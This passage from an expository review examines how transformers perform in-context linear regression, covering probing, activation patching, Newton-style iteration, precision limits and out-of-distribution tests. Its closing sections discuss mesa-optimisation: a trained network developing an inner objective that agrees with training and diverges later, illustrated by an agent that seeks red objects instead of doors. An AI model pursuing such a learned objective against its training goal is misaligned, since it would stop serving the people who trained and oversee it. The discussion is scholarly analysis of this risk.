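Even a perfect linear probe would not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose a network solves the two-example prompt without using the least squares coefficients, $(2,1)$, but one of its layers writes them into a part of the hidden state that no later layer reads. A probe would recover the coefficients without error, but deleting them would leave the prediction at 3. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) cites control tasks and information-theoretic bounds as evidence that a probe can decode information the network does not use.

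Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its hidden state by changing that state. In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts this intervention with probing, which only measures correlation. For the regression task, a second prompt could have the same inputs but outputs of 1 and 2, so that its coefficients are $(1,1)$. If the network uses the part of the hidden state where the probe found the coefficients, copying that part into the first run should lower the prediction for the input $(1,1)$ from 3 to 2. Akyürek and colleagues call their probing evidence preliminary and did not run this kind of intervention.

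A successful patch would still leave several algorithms possible, because gradient descent and least squares both produce coefficients. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives a method for determining, from recorded internal states, which candidate mechanisms a patching experiment can distinguish.

### Newton's iteration

If a transformer improves its answer from layer to layer, the rate of improvement may help identify the algorithm it uses. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to compare gradient descent with Newton's iteration, the Newton–Schulz method of matrix inversion mentioned earlier.

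To see how it works, let $m$ be a rough estimate of $1/s$ for some number $s$. Newton's iteration replaces $m$ with $2m - sm^2$. The relative error was $1 - sm$ and becomes

$$1 - s(2m - sm^2) = (1 - sm)^2 .$$

An error of 10% falls to 1%, then to 0.01%, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. For a matrix $S = \sum_n x_n x_n^\top$, the same rule is

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k ,$$

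and the regression coefficients after $k$ iterations are $M_k \sum_n y_n x_n$. As $M_k$ approaches the inverse of $S$, they approach the least squares solution.

In the two-example prompt, $S$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and the moment vector is $(2,4)$. If the iteration starts with $M_0 = 0.25\,I$, the first coefficients are $(0.5, 1)$, the same as after one gradient step of size 0.5. From then on, each Newton iteration doubles the number of equivalent gradient steps:

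| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.367 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.800 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.980 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9998 |

The equivalence is exact for any prompt when $M_0$ is a multiple of the identity. Fu and colleagues instead start from a multiple of $S$, so that the matrices also converge when $S$ has no inverse. This choice changes the early values but not how fast the matrices converge at the end.

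The two methods can therefore pass through the same predictions, and the predictions at one layer cannot tell them apart. What differs is the number of steps between one layer and the next. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $S$ to the smallest, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps of order

$$\kappa \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for gradient descent and }\; \log\kappa + \log\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for Newton's iteration.}$$

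The matching number of gradient steps would grow in proportion to depth if every layer took the same number of gradient steps, and exponentially if every layer performed the same number of Newton iterations.

### A prediction from every layer

Fu and colleagues used the same architecture, dimension and training setup as Garg and colleagues. A transformer normally produces a prediction only after its last layer, through a linear readout of the hidden state, so for each layer they froze the rest of the network and trained a new readout to predict $y$ from that layer's hidden states. Then, for each layer, they searched for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors.

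The predictions improved with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers improved them as much as hundreds of gradient steps did. In the last few layers, the predictions were already close to least squares and improved more slowly. The researchers found the same trends when they compared implied coefficients instead of errors.

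The agreement itself was high for both methods. At the best-matching steps, the similarity was 0.991 for Newton's iteration and 0.957 for gradient descent. The argument for a second-order method therefore depends mainly on speed. (A second-order method uses the curvature of the loss, which for linear regression is the covariance of the context inputs. A first-order method uses only gradients.)

A harder test used inputs with a variance of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten, with the directions chosen at random for each prompt. After training on such prompts, the transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for inputs with equal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. Since the directions changed with every prompt, a matrix stored in the weights could not have corrected for them. This is good evidence that the network computes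 covariance information from the prompt, which a single layer of linear attention cannot do.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can express Newton's iteration. Each token stores $M_k x_n$ beside its input $x_n$. This spreads the inverse over the context, so the hidden states need to grow only in proportion to the input dimension. The result is consistent with another experiment on 20-dimensional inputs, in which networks with hidden states of 32 or 64 numbers matched least squares but networks with smaller hidden states did not.

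However, the trained network cannot be following this construction literally, because it has only 12 layers. The construction performs one iteration per layer and needs eight more layers for setup and readout, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers.

### What the speed can establish

These results are hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent that takes one or a few steps per layer. Classical lower bounds show that no method using only gradients can match the speed of Newton's iteration, even with a fixed preconditioner. But attention layers can also access the curvature, by multiplying the inputs by one another directly.

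The results are also consistent with methods other than Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues found a similar linear trend for BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, so they claim only that transformers approximate *some* second-order method. GD++, the algorithm that trained linear-attention networks use, also converges at a second-order rate. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can achieve such rates, and they regard this as support for their conclusion.

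The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, like the earlier one over GD++, which combines a gradient step on the outputs with a change to the inputs. The experiments rule out only the version of the gradient-descent hypothesis without that change to the inputs. The two-layer construction in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* also shows that a fast method need not be iterative.

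The new readouts are another weak point. Each is in effect a linear probe for the answer, so it measures how much information a layer contains, not a prediction the network itself makes there. A readout could also make progress look faster than it is. If every layer took one gradient step and kept the earlier results in its hidden state, a readout could combine them, and a good combination can be much more accurate than the latest result alone.

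Two comparisons make this explanation unlikely. Conjugate gradient, a classical method, in effect chooses the best combination of such results for each problem, but it converged more slowly than the transformer. The researchers also trained new readouts for each layer of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes the prompt one token at a time. Its predictions did not improve with depth, so retraining a readout doesn't automatically make a network appear to run an iterative algorithm.

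Later layers may not use the information that the readouts recover. Counting iterations per layer also assumes that the network improves an estimate by repeating the same kind of step, but training doesn't require the layers to work this way. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether findings about simplified models apply to standard transformers. The limited precision of trained networks, covered in the next section, is evidence against both gradient descent and Newton's iteration as explanations of what these networks compute.

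### Two softmax heads of opposite sign

The weights of a smaller softmax network show its mechanism more directly. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* studies one layer of multi-head softmax attention without multi-layer perceptrons or layer normalisation. The main experiments used 40 examples in five dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.1. Training began from ordinary random weights.

Each head ended up with a simple structure that two numbers describe. One, $a_i$, multiplies the dot product of each context input with the query to give the attention score. The other, $v_i$, multiplies the head's weighted average of the outputs:

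$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{a_i x_n^\top x_q}}{\sum_m e^{a_i x_m^\top x_q}}\; y_n$$

A single head is a kernel regressor, which predicts a weighted average of the context outputs, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the query. With two heads, training produced one with $a \approx 0.13$ and $v \approx 3.5$ and another with almost exactly the same values but negative signs.

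When the scores are small, the softmax weight of example $n$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 \pm a\,(x_n - \bar x)^\top x_q\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average context input, and the sign is positive for one head and negative for the other. Subtracting the second head's average from the first removes the constant part, which would only contribute the mean of the outputs. The rest adds up:

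$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{2va}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,(x_n - \bar x)^\top x_q .$$

This is the debiased gradient step mentioned earlier, which starts from zero and subtracts the average from the inputs. The learned values give a step size of $2 \times 3.5 \times 0.13 = 0.91$, close to the 0.88 the paper's theory predicts. The best linear attention layer would use 0.86 on the same data.

The pair also shows why one softmax head does worse. A single head needs much larger scores to make its average depend on the query, and training gave it $a \approx 0.52$. By the estimate in the section on optimal weights, this concentrates its attention on the equivalent of about 10 of the 40 examples, compared with about 37 for each head of the pair. The pair can use smaller scores, and therefore more of the data, because the second head removes the unwanted average that small scores leave.

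The removal is a drawback on very short prompts. In the earlier two-example prompt, the two heads cancel completely. Over long prompts, the average input is close to zero, so the two kinds of step agree.

Adding more heads does not change the algorithm. In one run with four heads, one was positive, two were negative and the last stayed near zero, and together they computed nearly the same predictor as two heads. The analysis of training explains this pattern. Early on, $a_i$ and $v_i$ pull each other towards the same sign, while the gradient removes any excess in the sum of the $v_i$, because that excess adds the mean output to every prediction. Later, the loss is lowest when all the active heads have scores of the same strength. That strength depends on details such as the learning rate, since making $a$ smaller and $v$ larger barely changes the loss.

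When the input directions have different variances, the key and query weights also encode the input covariance, as in linear attention, and the pair approximates a preconditioned gradient step. Because this covariance is stored in the weights, the mechanism does not explain how Fu and colleagues' network handles new directions in every prompt. It does show that a layer with softmax can still take a gradient step, and the evidence comes from trained weights as well as predictions.

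*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies a related mechanism for classification. The algorithm is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that the step size does not depend on how steep the loss is.

### Tracing a circuit in a deeper network

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a different task, predicting the next item in a sequence of discrete states, and traces the calculation through a two-layer transformer with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). In one phase, the first attention layer averages over the sequence to find how often each state occurs, and an MLP turns these frequencies into a prediction. In another, the first layer combines each state with the one before it, and the second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current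 state and reads out what followed them.

Combining neighbouring states resembles the step that pairs $x$ with $y$ in a regression prompt. The later steps are harder to trace in regression, where the network may spread an approximate inverse over many tokens. But the candidate algorithms would store different quantities in those tokens. In Fu and colleagues' construction, every token keeps its original input and adds $M_k x_n$ beside it, whereas GD++ changes the inputs and subtracts the current predictions from the outputs. Researchers could look for these quantities in a trained network, alter them in one layer and check whether the final prediction changes by the amount either algorithm implies.

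## Tests of precision and of unfamiliar data

An algorithm such as least squares gives an answer for every prompt, including prompts unlike any in training. Hypotheses that agree on familiar data may therefore disagree on unfamiliar data, and researchers can distinguish them by changing the inputs, the task vectors or the size of the numbers. For example, stored and computed covariance led to different predictions on the two-example prompt, but lead to nearly the same predictions on long prompts from the training distribution.

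A related test is whether a network can reach high precision. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration approach the exact solution until rounding errors stop them, so a network that carries out either algorithm should get closer with each step.

Full transformers do badly on both tests. This clearly counts against the claim that they run textbook least squares, but the implications for other algorithms depend on which part of the prompt changes.

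### Where the error stops falling

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had also found. It then levelled off, with a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$ in the deepest networks, and 64 layers did little better than 32. Gradient descent in the same 32-bit arithmetic reaches an error about a million times lower.

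Part of the limit comes from multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's iteration need. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on single operations. Two layers could copy numbers between tokens or apply a linear map with an error of $10^{-8}$, but even eight layers had an error of $10^{-6}$ when multiplying numbers. They also prove that one layer with a single softmax head cannot square every number exactly. The head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which are linear in the tokens. If every number grows tenfold, the upper limit on this average also grows tenfold, but the squares grow a hundredfold. Multi-layer perceptrons can help, but the products in Akyürek and colleagues' construction are also approximate.

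Training also limits precision. Gated convolutions, which multiply one linear function of the tokens by another that combines several positions, can express gradient descent with an error of about $10^{-13}$. But when Liu and colleagues trained these networks on regression in the usual way, the networks were no more precise than transformers. Near the minimum of the loss, random differences in the gradient between batches of training prompts are much larger than the average gradient.

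Their remedy adjusts the learning rate according to how well gradients from different batches agree, and it averages successive updates. Trained this way, three-layer networks of gated convolutions or linear attention learned to output the gradient of a regression problem with an error of $10^{-13}$. Using such a network repeatedly as the gradient step in ordinary gradient descent solved the problem with an error of about $10^{-12}$.

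However, these networks received the true gradients as training targets, so they learned gradient descent from worked examples. The researchers have not achieved the same precision by training on final answers alone.

The levelling-off is good evidence that a 64-layer transformer does not use its extra layers to perform additional exact steps of gradient descent or Newton's iteration. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm the network approximates, because networks that can precisely express gradient descent also level off.

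### Larger outputs

If every output in a prompt doubles and the inputs stay the same, the least squares prediction doubles. So do the predictions of gradient descent from zero, principal component regression, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and a single linear-attention layer with stored covariance, which multiplies $\beta$ by a fixed matrix. A network that fails this test follows none of these rules, so stored covariance can't explain the failure.

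Liu and colleagues ran the test on a 12-layer transformer. Making the targets ten times larger raised its mean squared error by a factor of about $10^8$, whereas the error of any rule that is linear in the targets would rise by a factor of 100.

This result does not rule out that the transformer closely approximates gradient descent on familiar data. The three-layer linear-attention network had learned the gradient almost perfectly, yet it did nearly as badly as the transformer outside its training distribution. One possible reason is that three layers of linear attention can produce terms of up to the 27th degree in the numbers in the prompt. Training makes the unwanted terms tiny without removing them. If one of them contains the fifth power of the outputs, making the outputs ten times larger multiplies that term by $10^5$ and its square by $10^{10}$. The gated-convolution network lost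 far less accuracy outside its training distribution.

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) used a simple regression problem, $y = ax + b$ with a single input variable. They trained transformers with $a$, $b$ and $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, then tested them with larger coefficients. The table gives mean squared errors, excluding the first two predictions in each prompt. Least squares makes no error on the remaining predictions.

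| Standard deviation of the test coefficients | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

With the largest coefficients, the transformer did much worse than a crude average of the nearest examples. Its predictions also stopped at fixed limits, which the researchers call boundary values. For a network trained with the slope, intercept and input all between −5 and 5, the largest possible training output was 30. Given points on the line $y = 9x$, its predictions followed the line up to about 30, stayed at about 30 for somewhat larger inputs, and became erratic beyond that. Training on a wider range moved the limits outwards but made predictions less accurate for small numbers.

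Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trace these limits to the last normalisation step, which bounds the length of the hidden state just before the network computes its prediction. This limits the size of the prediction for all prompts, but the correct answer can be arbitrarily large, so no network with this step can match least squares on every prompt.

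Such a network could still compute the right answer internally and lose it only in the final normalisation. To test this, the researchers trained the same 12-layer network without that step, drawing inputs and coefficients from between −1 and 1. Both versions were accurate on prompts like those in training. When the range of the coefficients grew tenfold, the mean squared error was 27 with the normalisation and 36 without it. In the network with normalisation, doubling the range was already enough to raise the error from 0.002% of the variance of $y$ to 2%.

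They also found that attention narrows on unfamiliar queries. When queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the first layer's attention was equivalent to an even average over only 1.8 tokens. But flattening the attention, either after training or throughout it, did not restore accuracy, and neither did replacing softmax with linear attention. Narrow attention therefore accompanies the failure, but these experiments don't establish that it is the main cause.

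### Training on half of the space

A different test changes the directions of the inputs but not their size. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer of the kind Garg and colleagues used, on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The training inputs all came from a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace, while the task vectors covered all 20 dimensions. They then tested the network on inputs from the training subspace, from the ten dimensions at right angles to it, and from the full space.

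Given enough examples, least squares solves all three kinds of prompt exactly. The transformer did well on prompts from the training subspace but much worse on the other two kinds. When the researchers blended familiar and unfamiliar directions, its error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. They found nearly the same pattern in a second experiment, where the inputs covered the full space but the training task vectors were confined to ten dimensions.

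Even on familiar prompts, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there were enough examples to determine the answer. Training the transformer for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar regression rules cannot explain how these networks generalise. This holds for the textbook versions, which treat a direction the same way whether or not it occurred in training. A rule that stores covariance information treats directions absent from training differently, so it needs a separate calculation.

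### What stored covariance predicts

A single layer of linear attention trained on the same restricted inputs predicts $\beta^\top M x_q$, where $M has 400 entries. In a basis aligned with the training subspace, only 100 of these entries connect one direction in the subspace with another, and the training loss depends only on those 100. For them, the formula from the section on optimal weights gives a multiplier of $g = 40/51 \approx 0.78$ in every familiar direction. If the other 300 entries start near zero, they stay there, so the layer makes no use of unfamiliar directions.

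On inputs from the training subspace, the expected squared error is $10 \times 11/51 = 2.2$. On inputs at right angles to it, the layer predicts zero and its error is 10, the full variance of $y$. On inputs from the full space, the variance of $y$ is 20 and the expected error is

$$20 - 2g \cdot 10 + g^2 \cdot 10\left(1 + \frac{21}{40}\right) = 13.7 .$$

The second term is the gain from the ten familiar directions. The third comes mainly from the size of the layer's predictions, including sampling error from all 20 directions.

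More layers could take repeated steps with the same preconditioner. On prompts from the training subspace, the error would then approach zero. On other prompts, the steps would converge to least squares on only the part of each input that lies in the training subspace. For full-space prompts, the contribution of the other ten directions then acts as noise with an average variance of 10, and the expected error is $10(1 + 10/29) = 13.4$, so extra depth would hardly help.

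The same calculation covers restricted tasks, where the best single layer gives unfamiliar directions a weight of exactly zero.

| Restricted in training | Test prompts | Always predicting zero | Least squares | One layer, stored covariance | Many steps, stored covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training subspace | 10 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Inputs | At right angles | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Inputs | Full space | 20 | 0 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
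| Tasks | Training subspace | 10 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Tasks | At right angles | 10 | 0 | 11.5 | 13.4 |

The general pattern agrees with Hill and colleagues' curves, which are low in the training subspace and rise gradually to much higher values outside it. If each input is $t$ times its familiar part plus $1-t$ times its unfamiliar part, the single layer's expected error rises from 2.2 at $t = 1$ to 2.7 at $t = 0.75$, 4.2 at $t = 0.5$, 6.2 at $t = 0.25$ and 10 at $t = 0$.

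The agreement is not exact. Hill and colleagues also ran least squares on the familiar part of each input, which the results in the table approach as the number of steps grows, and the transformer's errors on blended inputs did not match those of least squares. The calculation also assumes linear attention, so applying it to their network, which has softmax, perceptrons and normalisation, is an inference.

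The experiment with restricted inputs has a further weakness as a test of algorithms. No training prompt constrains how the network should read an unfamiliar direction, so its response there may depend on its initial weights. Even for the linear layer, the general formula for the best layer, applied literally, puts a multiplier of 4 on every unfamiliar direction instead of zero. The training loss would be the same, but the error would be 134 on inputs at right angles to the training inputs and 178 on the full space. A transformer could run an accurate regression on what its first layer passes on and still fail because that layer distorts the new directions.

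### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar inputs

Restricting the training tasks gives a cleaner test, because the inputs still cover the whole space. When Hill and colleagues confined these tasks to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the network's error on familiar tasks levelled off after that number of examples, whereas least squares in 20 dimensions would need 20. The network had therefore learned which directions the task vectors use. It needed fewer examples as a result, but it makes errors when a task vector points in other directions.

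For task shifts, the step from linear attention to a full transformer also has direct support. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, confined the training tasks to an $r$-dimensional subspace and tilted the test tasks away from it by an angle $\theta$. They prove that on long noiseless prompts, the error of the best linear-attention layer approaches

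$$r \sin^2\theta .$$

With $r = 5$, the error is 0 for familiar tasks, 2.5 at 45 degrees and 5 at a right angle, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2-style network in 20 dimensions had the same errors once the prompts were long enough.

They then drew each training task from one of two five-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other. The covariance of these tasks covers all ten dimensions, so the linear layer should handle any task in the combined space. Kwon and colleagues prove that it does on long prompts. The error of the GPT-2-style network also fell nearly to zero for test tasks at every angle from one subspace to the other. This success on unfamiliar tasks is what we would expect if the network stored the task covariance, whereas a predictor that had learned the exact training distribution would treat every task as lying in one of the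 two subspaces.

Nonlinear functions gave a similar result. GPT-2-style networks trained on multiples of each of three cosine functions also predicted mixtures of them, but networks trained on multiples of only one did not. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise reports low error throughout the space spanned by the training functions.

Linear attention handles changes in the inputs less well, as the earlier theorem about covariate shift implies. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) tested this on differential equations, in which two coefficient functions define the task and a third function is the input. When the researchers changed either coefficient function, a linear transformer's error still fell as the prompt grew longer, but the network failed when they changed the distribution of the input function.

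A network can store which directions occur and still compute the covariance within them from the prompt. Fu and colleagues' transformer must have computed covariance information from its prompts. Training on more varied data also extends the range in which this works. Hill and colleagues trained a network on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size, and its error then grew much less when they made the inputs even larger.

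### A signature in the hidden states

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of unfamiliar data inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the hidden states of the input tokens just before the final readout and found the directions in which these states varied most. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were almost the same every time. They call these two directions a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation was larger, spread over more directions and differed from prompt to prompt.

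To test how well the signature identifies familiar data, the researchers measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched the usual ones, and defined a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts. For the network trained on half of the space, 94% of new familiar prompts fell in this region, compared with 19% of prompts at right angles to that half. For a network trained on the full space, both figures were above 90%. Prompts with a stronger signature also tended to have lower error.

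The signature is useful as a warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The network reads out its prediction with one fixed vector, so any accurate network has to place the answer along a fixed direction by the last layer, however it computed that answer.

A second measurement is also hard to interpret. The researchers took a network trained on restricted tasks and recovered the coefficients implied by its predictions. These had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. If the prompts used familiar task vectors, which lie entirely inside the subspace, any accurate method would give a length near zero outside it. An accurate method would also give an average length of about 3.1 inside the subspace, so the reported 0.35 is surprisingly small.

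### Prompts designed to mislead

In the tests so far, researchers chose in advance how to change the data. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues instead searched for small changes to a prompt that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. If two predictors run the same algorithm, a change that misleads one should mislead the other in the same way.

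On the two-example prompt, one gradient step of size 0.5 predicts $0.25\,(y_1 + 2y_2)$ at the query $(1,1)$, which is 1.5 when both outputs are 2. An attacker can raise this prediction to a target of 10 by changing $y_2$ to 19. Least squares predicts 11.5 on the same altered prompt, so the attack changes its prediction but misses the target.

Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing a single example can force a linear-attention layer to give any answer. Only the new example's input or its output has to be unusual. GPT-2-style networks, tested in 20 dimensions with 40 examples, were also vulnerable. Changing one input was usually enough, but attacks on the outputs generally had to change several. If a rule is linear in the outputs, changing one output is enough unless that example has zero weight. The need to change several is therefore another sign that full transformers do not respond linearly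 to large outputs.

Attacks calculated for one step of gradient descent worked on trained linear-attention layers. They also raised the errors of GPT-2-style networks, but did not produce the intended answers at any depth tested. This is strong evidence that those networks do not perform a single gradient step, which their accuracy already made unlikely.

The comparison with least squares was less symmetrical. Some transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares on prompts designed to mislead least squares, but their predictions differed much more from those of least squares on prompts designed to mislead the transformers. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

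Attacks also transferred well between networks with three or six layers that differed only in their random initial weights, but poorly between larger ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from the same training procedure. They acknowledge that the networks might instead implement the same algorithm with different parameters, since the experiments do not examine the internal steps.

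The second explanation is plausible because the search selects prompts on which one particular network goes wrong, so it will tend to find errors specific to that network. Two networks could approximate least squares equally well on ordinary prompts and make quite different errors on prompts selected this way.

Networks can also learn to resist the attacks. After training on prompts with three altered examples, they were much more robust even when seven of the 40 examples were altered, with only a small or moderate loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. A single changed output can move a least-squares prediction by any amount, so these networks must have learned a different rule, at least for prompts with outliers.

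## From regression models to language models

The regression experiments are interesting partly because of a larger claim that language models learn from their prompts by running an optimiser inside the forward pass. If this is true, ordinary training has produced a second learning algorithm that nobody designed.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this possibility mesa-optimisation. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent on a network's weights is an optimiser in this sense. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser. The training loss is the base objective, and the objective inside the network is the mesa-objective.

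Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do so. Likewise, a network that makes small errors may not be minimising anything as it runs. Showing that a network's outputs match those of gradient descent is therefore not enough to show that it is a mesa-optimiser.

The safety concern is that the two objectives might agree in training and diverge later. In an example from the same paper, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek red things instead, and would then head for other red objects once the doors are blue.

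### Learning from sequences

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for mesa-optimisation in networks trained on a task closer to language modelling. Regression training forces a network to learn from context, so they instead trained transformers simply to predict the next element of a sequence.

In the basic task, each element is a vector, and the next one is $s_{t+1} = W s_t$ plus noise. The matrix $W$ is a random rotation or reflection, drawn afresh for every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the elements so far. The hypothesis is that the network fits its own matrix $\Phi$ by reducing

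$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a noiseless sequence begins $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$. It contains two input–output pairs, and one gradient step of size 1 from $\Phi = 0$ gives

$$\Phi = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

which is a quarter turn. Applied to the last element, it correctly predicts $(0,-1)$. (One step is enough here only because the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles.)

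The network first has to form these pairs, since each token holds a single element. In seven-layer softmax transformers, linear probes recovered the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The first layer also attended to the current and previous tokens regardless of the data. When the researchers showed the network only part of each state, so that prediction required a longer history, the probes recovered elements from further back.

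The evidence for the fitting step is strongest in the smallest model, a single layer of linear attention whose input already contained the pairs. Its weights had the same form as weights the researchers had constructed to perform a gradient step, and its outputs matched that step's once they fitted the step size and the initial $\Phi$. In a six-layer model, the researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost no accuracy, but the resulting formula did not exactly match any algorithm they had constructed.

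They therefore probed the deeper models. Their multi-layer construction gradually multiplies each input by an approximate inverse of the context's covariance, after which one gradient step gives the ridge solution. Probes for these transformed inputs and for the next element became more accurate with depth and longer contexts. The same was true of full transformers with softmax and perceptrons. Their errors also closely followed those of the construction with one step per layer. This agreement is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the construction for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network. However, they did not alter the probed quantities to check that the network uses them.

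Another experiment helps assess a rival explanation, the induction head. This is a two-layer circuit that finds earlier elements similar to the current one, using softmax to pick out the best match, and copies what came next. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. For inputs with enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer, which does the pairing. Both explanations include that step, but the later layers were therefore not picking out single matches as an induction head would.

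Finally, the researchers gave the trained networks regression prompts in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The error rose briefly at first, then fell as examples accumulated, although the networks had never trained on such prompts. A network that pairs every token with the next also pairs $y_1$ with $x_2$, which is meaningless, and $n$ examples produce $n-1$ such pairs. Least squares run on the same overlapping pairs also had a brief early rise in error. Training a separator token to put between examples reduced the problem.

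Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimisation and call for more work outside such controlled settings. A talk on the research, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, says more bluntly that the work hardly addresses language models and concerns a "very, very toyish setting".

### Does a regression rule search for anything?

A single layer of linear attention barely fits the definition of an optimiser, because it never tries or revises a candidate answer. Least squares by matrix inversion is also a doubtful case, because it computes the coefficients with the smallest error directly. Repeated gradient steps fit better, since each step improves on the coefficients from the previous one. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through parameters in this way.

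It is harder to say whether the objective is explicitly represented. In the constructions, the tokens hold the error on each example, and the layers compute a gradient from these errors. No token holds the total squared error, and no layer compares this total for different coefficients. One could argue that the gradient formula represents the objective well enough, but the definition does not settle this. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

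The inner objective can differ from the training objective. Training reduces the error on the query, while the inner rule reduces the error on the context examples. With noisy outputs, these objectives conflict unless the inner rule includes a suitable penalty, as ridge regression does.

The regression prompts given to the sequence models show a mismatch like the one in the red-door example. Predicting each token from the previous one was a good inner objective for the training sequences. On regression prompts, the same objective includes the meaningless pairs, and reducing it makes the answers worse.

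This mismatch has limited consequences because the search covers only the coefficients for one prompt, and the objective depends only on numbers in that prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". A fixed regression rule does not choose between plans, so finding such a rule in a network is weak evidence about whether networks develop goals of that kind.

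### The comparison with LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues raise the most detailed objections to extending the claim to language models. They mainly tested LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model long since superseded, so their measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but their arguments about method still matter.

One objection is that the regression models are trained on the same task they are tested on, whereas ordinary text rarely takes the form of examples followed by a query. The sequence-prediction experiments partly answer this, because those networks were not trained on regression prompts. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general answer. If training sequences come from different sources, the start of a sequence carries information about its source, and a network that uses this information predicts the rest better. Next-token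 training therefore rewards learning from context even when nobody designs the data for it. But the argument applies to any architecture, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent in particular.

Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. If $x$ and $y$ each occupied that many entries, the constructed key matrix would have 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, and more than 99.99% of it would be zeros. LLaMA's matrices had a far smaller share of near-zero weights. This rules out a literal copy of the construction but little else, because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden states and adjusting the weights to match would fill the matrices with nonzero numbers without changing any prediction.

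A similar reply applies to their observation that the weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during part of its training while its accuracy with examples in the prompt stayed about the same. Many different weights can implement one algorithm, so this shows only that a single hand-built setting of the weights is an incomplete explanation of how the model uses those examples.

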